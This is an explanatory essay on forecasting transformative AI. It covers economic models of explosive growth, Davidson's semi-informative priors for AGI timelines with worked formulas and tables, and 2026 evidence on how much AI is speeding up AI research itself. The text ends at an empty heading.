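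*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to several research sectors, where progress in one helps the others. Its model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, where AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, output reached infinity within six years.

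This is a much weaker requirement than the robots of 2021, which could do every job. But the six years are counted from the start of the process, and the simulation does not predict when that will be. Ord also gives a reason not to take the infinity literally. Growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if the time each loop takes shrinks towards zero. If developers need at least three months to train and test each new system, six years allow only 24 rounds, and 24 finite improvements could add up to an enormous one but not an infinite one.

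### Weak links

The economists Charles I. Jones and Christopher Tonetti doubt that automation will have such quick effects. Their paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) treats the economy as a chain of tasks that must all be done, so the slowest tasks limit the whole chain. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

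The key number in their model is again an elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. They set it at 0.3, which means that doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another. They estimate that the cognitive tasks people now do make up a third of the economy. If AI performed all of them with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than a fifth. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise by half, with 0.75 it would more than triple, and with 1 it would be infinite.

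This calculation probably understates the gain because it holds everything else constant. People who used to do cognitive work would presumably move to the remaining tasks and raise output there too. Still, the gain is finite at any elasticity below 1.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If machines keep improving as fast as they have across American business as a whole, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless only people can do some essential tasks.

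The computer-industry scenario supposes that the whole economy starts to behave like the computer sector, which is close to what forecasters of a new era have in mind. But it already looks too fast, because its simulated growth starts at 4.2% a year in 2020, about twice the recent American rate.

The slower scenario also has a weakness, because it relies on ChatGPT's estimates of how much work machines have taken over since 1950. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when companies had automated them, a measurement they call "heroic." Using these estimates, they find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

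Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti largely agree, since growth in their model also explodes once machines can do everything. They disagree mostly about how quickly AI can take over the last and hardest tasks, which may include rewiring an old building or calming a patient with dementia at night. If 5% of tasks always need people, infinite productivity in the other 95% raises output less than fourfold at an elasticity of 0.3. Growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining work.

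### Results that turn on one number

A further objection is that such models can switch from slow growth to infinity after a tiny change in one number, which economists call a knife-edge. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a number Φ measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself when people always keep a shrinking share of the work. Growth explodes if Φ is 1 or above. If Φ is below 1, growth per person eventually settles at Φ × n / (1 − Φ), where n is population growth. With population growing by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.8 gives 4% growth, 0.9 gives 9% and 0.95 gives 19%.

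Their estimate from American business as a whole is 0.95. Nobody can measure Φ precisely enough to know whether it is 0.9 or 1, so we cannot use the model to predict whether growth will settle at 9% or explode in the very long run. The model is more useful for the next few decades, because with Φ so close to 1 the economy takes a very long time to approach its final growth rate.

Davidson raises the same objection to forecasts of steady growth. An explosion requires only that the feedback exceed some threshold, but constant growth usually requires it to have exactly the right strength. He cites the economist Jakub Growiec's proof that this holds for a wide class of models. Some process might keep the feedback at that strength. In a model by Pietro Peretto, new companies appear at just the rate needed to spread research more thinly and keep growth constant. But the number of companies would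 then have to grow faster than the population, which is hard to reconcile with the rise of very large companies in many industries.

Davidson's answer is good but limited. Knife-edges are equally a reason to distrust any exact date for an explosion and the assumption that growth will stay at 2%, but they do not make an explosion any more likely than a slowdown.

Economists from both sides of the argument have since worked together on *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Korinek had helped write the paper with the six-year simulation, and Jones the one about weak links. The new paper describes modest, substantial and extreme paths to 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. A gain that small would not rule out a later explosion. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the economy that eventually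 explodes and the one that eventually stagnates follow almost the same path for the next 75 years.

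## How does the choice of a starting date change a forecast?

Growth models describe what might follow once AI can do research, but they do not predict when it will be able to. One way to estimate the date is to count the years of failure to build AGI, but anyone who thinks the computer began a new era has to decide whether earlier failures are evidence.

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson calculates how much the choice of starting date matters. He deliberately uses very little evidence, imagining someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only annual updates on how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet.

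### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was initially equally likely. After s successes in N trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1)/(N + 2). As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains, this amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After three sunrises, the probability of a fourth is 4/5, which is more sensible than certainty.

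No attempt to build AGI has succeeded, so after n failed years the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). Counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 gives 64 failed years by the end of 2020, so the chance for 2021 was 1 in 66, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was about 20%.

The rule gives probabilities that are too high at the start of the count. With no failures yet, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%, although nothing about the world has changed. The same reasoning would lead us to expect a building finished a month ago to stand for about another month, because it ignores what we know about other buildings. The high initial estimate also inflates the forecast for 2036, since 64 failures only partly correct it.

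Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who commented on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (Davidson, 2021), defended the plain rule. He pointed out that the Dartmouth organisers were extremely optimistic. Their proposal, however, promised a significant advance on at least one problem in a summer, which is far less than AGI. Sempere also pointed out that whether the rule counts time in days or years hardly matters after several decades. Davidson agreed, but replied that the units stop mattering only once the rule gives a high probability that AGI already exists.

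A better argument against the plain rule is that its failed prediction is evidence against it. Suppose that in 1956 we had given a 20% chance to AGI being impossible and an 80% chance to Laplace's rule being right. The rule implied that AGI would almost certainly arrive by 2020, so when it didn't, the chance that AGI is impossible would have risen to more than 90%. The chance of AGI by 2036 would then be below 2%.

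### Four choices instead of one rule

Davidson still counts failures but lets the forecaster choose four inputs. The regime start-time is when the count begins. The trial definition sets what qualifies as one attempt, such as a year of research. The first-trial probability is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. The number of virtual successes determines how strongly later failures change that estimate.

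If the first-trial probability is 1/X and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(X + n/v). For example, if the chance starts at 1/100, then after 100 failures it falls to 1/110 with ten virtual successes and to 1/1,100 with a tenth of a virtual success. Davidson finds the first change too small and the second too large, and prefers to use between a half and one virtual success.

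With one virtual success, the formulas are simple enough to work by hand:

- chance of AGI next year = 1/(X + n)
- chance of AGI within m years = m/(X + n + m − 1)

The second formula comes from multiplying the chances of failing in each of the m years. These are (X + n − 1)/(X + n), then (X + n)/(X + n + 1), and so on. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (X + n − 1)/(X + n + m − 1) as the chance of failing every year. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success. If X is 2, the formula is the same as Laplace's rule.

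The formula also makes the first-trial probability easier to interpret. A value of 1/300 means that, before research began, we would have given a 50% chance of success within 299 years and a 25% chance within a century.

### Where does the first-trial probability come from?

*Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), written before Davidson published, opens by contrasting ideal mathematical papers with those whose readers must search for scattered assumptions. Here, the first-trial probability is the most important assumption to find, because it changes the result more than any other input.

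Davidson estimates the annual chance of developing AGI by comparing it with other ambitious projects. He finds it most informative to compare AGI with technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. His eleven successful examples took a median of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failures, he adjusts downward to a conservative estimate of 1/300, with 1/50 as an optimistic one. Famous mathematical conjectures suggest about 1/170, based on better data but a task less similar to developing AGI. He also reasons that AGI should be less likely in any given year than a transformative technology of any kind. If there have been two such transformations in history, this suggests an upper limit of about 1/130.

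He considers all these arguments fairly weak. His preferred range runs from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. (Epoch AI's guide gives the best guess as 4%, but that is the forecast for 2036 that results from it.)

Sempere objected that this procedure may count the same failure twice. We may call AGI "highly ambitious" only because nobody has built it, and then lower our estimate of its chance again for each year without success. Davidson thought the description would also have fitted in 1956, since AGI would automate nearly all labour. But he conceded that knowing about the failure might have influenced his range, in which case the range is too low.

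### From 2020 to 2036, and again from 2026

If serious efforts to build AGI began in 1956, 64 yearly trials had failed by the end of 2020. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI in the next 16 years, through the end of 2036, was 16/(300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%. With 1/100, it was 16/(100 + 64 + 15), or 8.9%. If serious efforts began only in 2000, 20 trials had failed instead of 64, and the chance with 1/100 rises to 12%.

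Davidson considers 2000 as a starting date because that was roughly when a billion dollars could first buy machines with about the computing power of a human brain, according to an estimate by his colleague Joe Carlsmith. He also considers a much earlier date, 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols.

| First-trial probability | Start in 1650 | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 |
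|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 3.7% | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 3.3% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The starting date has a limited effect on the forecast because X and n enter the formula only as a sum. Moving the start back by one year has the same effect as raising X by one. Starting in 1956 instead of 2000 therefore adds 44 to the sum, while choosing a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 instead of 1/100 adds 900. Someone who always expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure, whichever decades they are. The date matters most for optimists, because counting more years of failure lowers their forecasts more.

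By the end of 2026, 70 years will have passed since 1956 without AGI, leaving ten until the end of 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by then is 10/(300 + 70 + 9), or 2.6%, down from 4.2%.

Almost all of this fall comes from the approaching deadline. The chance for a single year has fallen only from 1/364 to 1/370. If we still look sixteen years ahead, to the end of 2042, the probability is again 4.2%. If nothing happens, a forecast for a fixed date must fall as the date approaches, even if the forecaster's estimate for any single year hardly changes.

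### Do seven thousand years of failure count?

A sceptic might start counting failures much earlier, perhaps from 5000 BCE, because people have tried to automate their work since the first societies. The formula then gives about a 0.2% chance of AGI by 2036, whatever first-trial probability we choose.

Counting every year equally treats a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year with computers and paid researchers. Davidson corrects for this by weighting each year, with the average year from 1956 to 2020 counting as one. He tries weights based on world population, on growth in world output, and on growth in French output per person, which he uses as a rough measure of technological progress. Depending on the weights, the nearly seven thousand years before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 modern years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast for 2036 is then about 3%.

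Because most progress is recent, most of the long record without AGI is only weak evidence against it. That record would be strong evidence if progress had always been equally fast. But adjusting for the acceleration still leaves more than a century's worth of failures before 1956, so it does not justify ignoring everything that happened before the computer.

### How a computing boom enters the forecast

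A calendar year is a crude unit even within the computer age, because AI research had far fewer researchers and much weaker machines in 1960 than in 2020. Davidson therefore also tries defining a trial as a 1% rise in total AI research to date, or as a 1% rise in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system.

He defines trials as percentage increases because he does not know even roughly how much effort AGI requires. If every year of one researcher's work were a separate trial, a field that kept growing exponentially would produce most of its trials in the last few years. The forecast would then concentrate around a particular date, which is unreasonable for someone so uncertain. With percentages, steady exponential growth produces the same number of trials every year, and faster growth produces more. Compute that grows fivefold in a year goes through about 162 increases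 of 1%, compared with about 46 a year for compute that doubles every eighteen months.

To compare these trials with calendar years, Davidson takes 4.3% a year as the normal rate of growth, which is the average growth of American research effort from 1930 to 2014. AI research grew by about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers, so one year of AI research counted as about two and a half ordinary research years. The 64 years of failure therefore count as 160, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(300 + 160 + 39), or 8%, about twice the calendar-year figure.

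Fast growth at a constant rate can raise this forecast only so far, because it multiplies the past failures as well as the remaining attempts. Even if each year counted as a thousand attempts, the chance would only approach 16/80, or 20%, the figure Laplace's rule gave at the start. A higher forecast requires a later starting date or inputs that grow faster in the future than they did in the past.

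A computing boom can count as many years of ordinary research. Between about 2012 and 2019, better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed result in image recognition 44-fold, or about five and a half halvings. The total amount of AI research roughly doubled over the same period. Davidson infers that one doubling of research is equivalent to about five doublings of compute. Research growing by 4.3% a year doubles every 16.5 years, so each doubling of compute counts as about 3.3 years of research at that growth rate.

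We can apply this conversion to more recent figures. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates for leading language models, each calendar year counts as 7.6 ordinary years. If budgets stopped rising and only chips kept improving at their current rate, each calendar year would count as 1.9 ordinary years.

Suppose the fivefold growth lasts until the end of 2030 and budgets then stop rising. Davidson's compute count starts with a dollar's worth of computing in 1956, and by the end of 2026 it will include about 240 ordinary years' worth of failed attempts. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 7%, and nearly three quarters of that falls in 2027 through 2030. A forecast based on compute assigns the most probability to the years in which developers increase their spending fastest.

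That is reasonable if more compute brings AGI closer. If AGI instead requires an idea that more compute cannot supply, the boom increases the number of trials in the formula but adds little to the chance of success.

### A late start can make a hard task look closer

The starting date can also depend on compute. Davidson considers the view that developers had no chance of building AGI until they could run a system as powerful as the brain for about two weeks, long enough to remove its faults. By Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, this takes 10²¹ operations. Training GPT-3, a 2020 language model, took about 300 times as many, so on this view the starting date had only recently passed.

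He combines this late start with a very pessimistic guess about difficulty, giving even odds of AGI once developers use as much computation as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, which Ajeya Cotra put at 10⁴¹ operations. For comparison, he also tries an optimistic guess, with even odds at the 10²⁴ operations that a brain performs in thirty years, and starts that count in 1956 instead.

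The pessimistic guess gives about a 17% chance of AGI by 2036, and the optimistic one about 12%. GPT-3 had come close to 10²⁴ operations without being AGI, which counts heavily against the optimistic guess. Hardly any failures count against the pessimistic guess, because the late starting date excludes them. A forecaster can therefore believe that AGI is much harder and still expect it sooner, only because of the date from which failures are counted.

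### The forecast of 2021

Davidson's results depend more on how he defines a trial than on the starting date, unless the first-trial probability is high. The table gives his estimates, as of the end of 2020, of the probability of AGI by 2036. The low, central and high columns also use different forecasts of how quickly research and compute would grow.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a start in 2000 |
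|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% rise in research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% rise in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central compute figure already gives half its weight to a late start, which is one reason it is so high.

For his overall estimate, Davidson gave each definition an initial weight of 30% and reserved the last 10% for the possibility that AGI can never be built. He then reduced the weight of the versions that had given AGI the highest probability of arriving by 2020. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With more cautious or more aggressive inputs, the chance by 2036 ranged from 1% to 18%.

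These 2021 results included some chance of AGI in years that have since passed. Davidson calculated that if nobody had built AGI by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%. Nobody had, so the method's estimate fell over a period when AI improved very quickly.

### Was there ever a first trial?

Some critics reject the whole framework because it assumes that every trial has the same chance of success. They argue that no amount of effort in ancient Greece would have produced an electric light bulb, because inventors first needed a source of current, better materials and some understanding of electricity. Once they had these, several of them built working bulbs within decades. On this view, it makes no sense to ask for the probability of a "first trial", because the early attempts had no chance and the later ones were almost bound to succeed.

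The critics are right that a lottery poorly describes the full history of an invention, but it describes the last stage better. Defenders can point to Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of materials for the light bulb filament, much like drawing lottery tickets. His search came late, when the other requirements were already in place.

Davidson accepts that a constant chance is unrealistic and tests how much this assumption matters. In one variation, AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. The chance of completing all of them is very low at first, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. He keeps the chance of success in the first hundred years at 25%. The forecast for 2036 then rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. If success was never likely in the 1960s, failure then is weak evidence, and more of the probability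 belongs to later years.

The critics' objection is, if anything, a reason to start the count when the necessary tools became available, which raises the forecast probability of AGI. So it does not by itself favour a later arrival date.

The variation is limited, however, by its assumption that we have no idea how many of the achievements remain. Suppose we knew that three unrelated achievements were still missing and that researchers had worked on each since 1956. Even under Laplace's generous rule, each would have a 20% chance of completion by 2036, so the chance of completing all three would be only 0.8%, compared with 20% if just one were missing. Knowing what is left to do can therefore matter far more than the starting date.

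### What the method can still do in 2026

Davidson left out evidence about what AI systems can do because he wanted a starting point to which forecasters could add it. He acknowledged that some people consider it the most important evidence. In 2020 it was a reason to lower the forecast for the next few years, because AI was nowhere near able to run a company or conduct scientific research.

By 2026, recent AI progress has become the main evidence. Cheap models answer PhD-level science questions, and agents complete long pieces of work. The calendar-year version counts the years since 2020 only as six failures, so it would give the same answer if AI had not improved at all. A forecaster who relied on it today would ignore nearly everything we have learned about the question since Davidson wrote.

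The method is still useful for judging arguments from the past, such as the claim that AGI must be far away because researchers have failed for seventy years. Seventy years of failure lower a yearly chance of 1/300 only to 1/370. Anyone who puts the chance by 2036 below 1% needs another reason, such as an expectation from the start that AGI would take many centuries or a belief that today's systems lack something essential. To get a high probability from this method, enthusiasts have to assume that AGI was fairly easy all along and explain why the failures before 2000 should not count.

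It also supplies a prior, the probability we start from before looking at today's systems. Suppose we take Davidson's 4.6%, and judge that systems as capable as today's would be twenty times as likely to exist in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it does not. The odds rise from about 1 to 21 to nearly even, and the probability to 49%. If the systems would be only three times as likely, it rises to about 13%. (The growth of compute is already part of the 4.6%, so we must not count it again as evidence.)

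Nobody can measure that factor directly, and Davidson's starting point is also uncertain. He proposed checking the method against technologies that people in 1920 expected to transform the century, but had not done so. Until someone does, we cannot tell whether events that the method gives an 8% chance happen about 8% of the time.

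## Is AI now speeding up research, including research on AI?

Good's argument and the growth models that followed it depend on machines doing research. AI systems now do some of it, so forecasters can begin to measure the effect instead of assuming it.

### The argument from research effort

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add together the thinking that people and AI contribute to research. The supply of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI's contribution as the number of human researchers who could do the same work, and estimate that this number grows at least 25-fold a year. That is growth of at least 2,400%, or about 600 times the human rate.

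The factor of 25 comes from multiplying two trends. Each year, the computing power available to run AI systems grows about 2.5-fold, and the amount a system needs for a given level of performance falls about tenfold. The tenfold fall fits the rapid drop in the price of AI performance.

Growth this fast hardly affects total research while AI's share is tiny, but then AI quickly comes to do most of it. The table uses a made-up starting point at which AI does one ten-thousandth as much research as people.

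| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.01 | 100 | |
| 1 | 104 | 0.25 | 104 | 4% |
| 2 | 108 | 6.25 | 114 | 10% |
| 3 | 112 | 156 | 269 | 135% |
| 4 | 117 | 3,906 | 4,023 | 1,400% |

An observer in year 1 would notice nothing, so a normal pace of research today is only weak evidence against the argument.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a hundredfold increase in research effort over a year would speed up research only about 30-fold, because some work would be duplicated. Ideas also become harder to find, so fitting a century of progress into a decade would require total effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade, or roughly double every year. They expect more growth than that even in their conservative scenario, in which AI effort grows fivefold a year once it has caught up with human effort.

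Each step has a weak point. The 4% figure describes researchers in general, but AI companies have hired much faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that research staff at leading AI developers grows about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, machine effort in AI research grows perhaps 18 times as fast as human effort, rather than 600 times.

The tenfold gain in efficiency lets the same chips run ten times as many copies of a system, but many weak researchers may not achieve as much as one good one. Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that their estimate leaves out improvements in ability, so it could be far too low. The true figure could therefore be well above or below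 25.

They also have to assume that AI will match people's total research effort, which they expect within two decades and perhaps much sooner. They base this largely on benchmarks, and concede that real research is less tidy, since researchers have to choose directions and wait days for results.

The last step, from thinking to technology, may be the weakest. Drug trials take time however clever their designers are, and laboratories have limited equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a case in which each extra researcher working in parallel contributes less. A ten-million-fold rise in effort then makes progress only a little more than ten times as fast, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that "the case no longer seems clear". But they argue that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest, and that abundant thinking would let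 laboratories choose much better experiments.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system, predicts the shapes of proteins. The company estimates that laboratories would have needed 80 years to produce the structures that AlphaFold predicted in one year. But a predicted structure is only one step towards a drug, so this does not mean that medicine now advances 80 times as fast.

### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. For example, if 80% of a 100-hour job becomes ten times faster, that part takes 8 hours and the rest still takes 20, so the whole job is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the faster part took no time, the whole job would be only five times faster.

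Figures for AI's effect on research can therefore differ widely without contradicting each other. In the same year, a company may produce eight times as much code, finish certain tasks four times as fast and improve its products twice as fast. Only the last is a research speed-up, which is how many times faster research advances with AI than without it.

### Code, tasks and experiments

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, includes figures of the first two kinds. By May 2026, the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

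Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The company would probably not have assigned an engineer to them for that long, so the fixes were worth less to it than four years of an engineer's work.

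A poll of 130 research staff in March 2026 comes closer to measuring the speed of tasks. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as without any AI, on the same kinds of projects. If that were true of work that takes up 80% of their time, they would be 2.5 times as fast overall, by Amdahl's law.

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work, however. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection of the tasks. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed that it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is out of date, because AI systems have improved so much since then, and METR (2026) describes newer data on how AI speeds up programmers. But the error in self-assessment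 still matters. Anthropic cites METR's research as a reason to think that its own poll overstates the gain, and METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

Anthropic also tests how well Claude runs experiments towards a goal that someone else has set. It asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so Anthropic warns against reading these results as a speed-up of real training.

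In another experiment, AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the results with weak supervision and with correct answers. The agents closed 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

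AI's ability to choose the next step in research is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models for a next step without showing them what happened afterwards. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Assuming all decisions resemble one of these two groups, Claude would give better advice overall only if researchers took a wrong turn more than two thirds of the time.

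### Can AI choose good experiments?

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, ran a fairer comparison, scored by the results of real experiments. On each of eight AI research tasks, a person or an AI model proposes experiments and draws conclusions, while the same AI programmer writes and runs all the code. This separates the quality of the ideas from skill at programming. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

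They measure how much computing each participant needs to reach the same result. If the expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. There were only eight tasks, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37.

The best models need less and less computing to match an expert's result. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores, measured against the experts' scores, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The efficiency gains are still valuable to a company whose researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments.

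Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, and they chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results. Deciding which problems deserve the effort is a separate skill, and models seem much worse at it. TASTE, a benchmark from Anthropic, tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for safety research. On its 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers.

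### How much faster is AI itself improving?

METR tried to measure the research speed-up directly at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on models, compute and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

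According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

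Faster progress can have causes other than AI. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check that guess. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster.

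If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of that speedup on a log scale, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power 0.8). If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same share means AI alone makes it about 1.3 times as fast.

Neither figure conflicts with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, because research also needs computing power for experiments, which AI assistance does not directly increase. Suppose, for illustration, that progress rises with the square root of research labour when computing power stays the same. Staff who get four times as much done would then double the pace of progress. To make progress 1.7 times as fast, they would need to get nearly three times as much done.

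AI very probably speeds up AI research at Anthropic, but how much is uncertain. The effect is also becoming harder to measure, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the same of the relevant skills in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In METR's tests, Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours, close to the longest the tests could measure.

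### Why the evidence leaves experts divided

In July 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought together researchers and policy experts to discuss the automation of AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that existing evidence, including benchmarks, was not enough to measure or forecast this automation. They knew of no benchmark for proposing experiments or for setting the direction of research. TasteVal has since partly filled the gap for proposing experiments.

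Better data may not end the disagreement, because the experts disagree about how research works. Toner and colleagues describe four possibilities:

- AI automates more and more of the work, and each improvement speeds up the next until progress explodes.
- AI automates more and more of the work, but the improvements shrink and progress levels off.
- Some tasks resist automation and hold back the rest, as in Amdahl's law.
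- People keep finding new tasks that only they can do, so they remain central even if progress is very fast.

All four can look alike in the early years. When AI takes over another group of tasks, people who expect an explosion see the remaining bottlenecks shrinking. Sceptics reply that AI has taken over the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, so its success there is weak evidence that it will succeed at the rest.

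The evidence from 2026 fits the sceptics' description well. METR's estimate covers well-defined tasks, TasteVal's experts and models worked on problems that others had chosen, and the agents in Anthropic's safety experiment had a score to aim for. A sceptic can therefore accept all these results and still expect progress to slow when the remaining work is mostly judgement.

Anthropic's first answer is that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well, while ideas as important as the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) come years apart. Its second is that AI may eventually acquire judgement, as it has other skills it once lacked. The first answer is stronger, because a company could greatly speed up routine research without a machine that has good judgement. However, the work still done by humans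 would limit the overall speedup (Amdahl's law).

### Will the loop grow or fade?

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959 as an example of a research feedback loop that faded at once. The copier presumably saved its makers some time as they designed the next model. For a loop to keep growing, each doubling of research effort must at least double the software's performance, many times in a row. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance of this once AI does the research.

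Assuming the numbers of chips and researchers stay fixed, Tadepalli divides the condition into two. Efficiency is how much research AI gets done per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Capability is the share of tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and each soon gets too little compute. The loop needs both to improve fast enough, because the slower one limits its speed.

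The evidence is less clear for efficiency, which Tadepalli estimates has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates, measured logarithmically, is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1 beyond which gains in efficiency outweigh the rising difficulty of finding more.

With a ratio of 1.07, progress would accelerate gently at first. In Tadepalli's equations, once AI does nearly all the research, each doubling of the accumulated research would take about 5% less time than the one before. But the 95% range for the ratio runs from 0.45 to 2.52. At 0.45, each doubling would take 46% longer than the last and the feedback loop would fade, while at 2.52, each would take about a third as long as the last and progress would explode.

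Capability looks much safer, with a ratio of 3.45, but this depends on a strong assumption. Tadepalli starts from METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete with 50% success has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If long tasks are the only hard ones, and AI research contains the same mix of lengths as METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. At that rate, if people did half the work today, they would do about 3% of it 13 months later. But short tasks can also be hard, for instance when nobody can say in advance what a good answer looks like, so the true pace may be much slower.

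Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the ranges only reflect the spread of published estimates. The model also leaves out whether a shortage of computing power for experiments or training could stop the loop. According to the model, better data on efficiency would do more to settle the question than better data on all its other inputs combined.

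### Forecasts in late 2026

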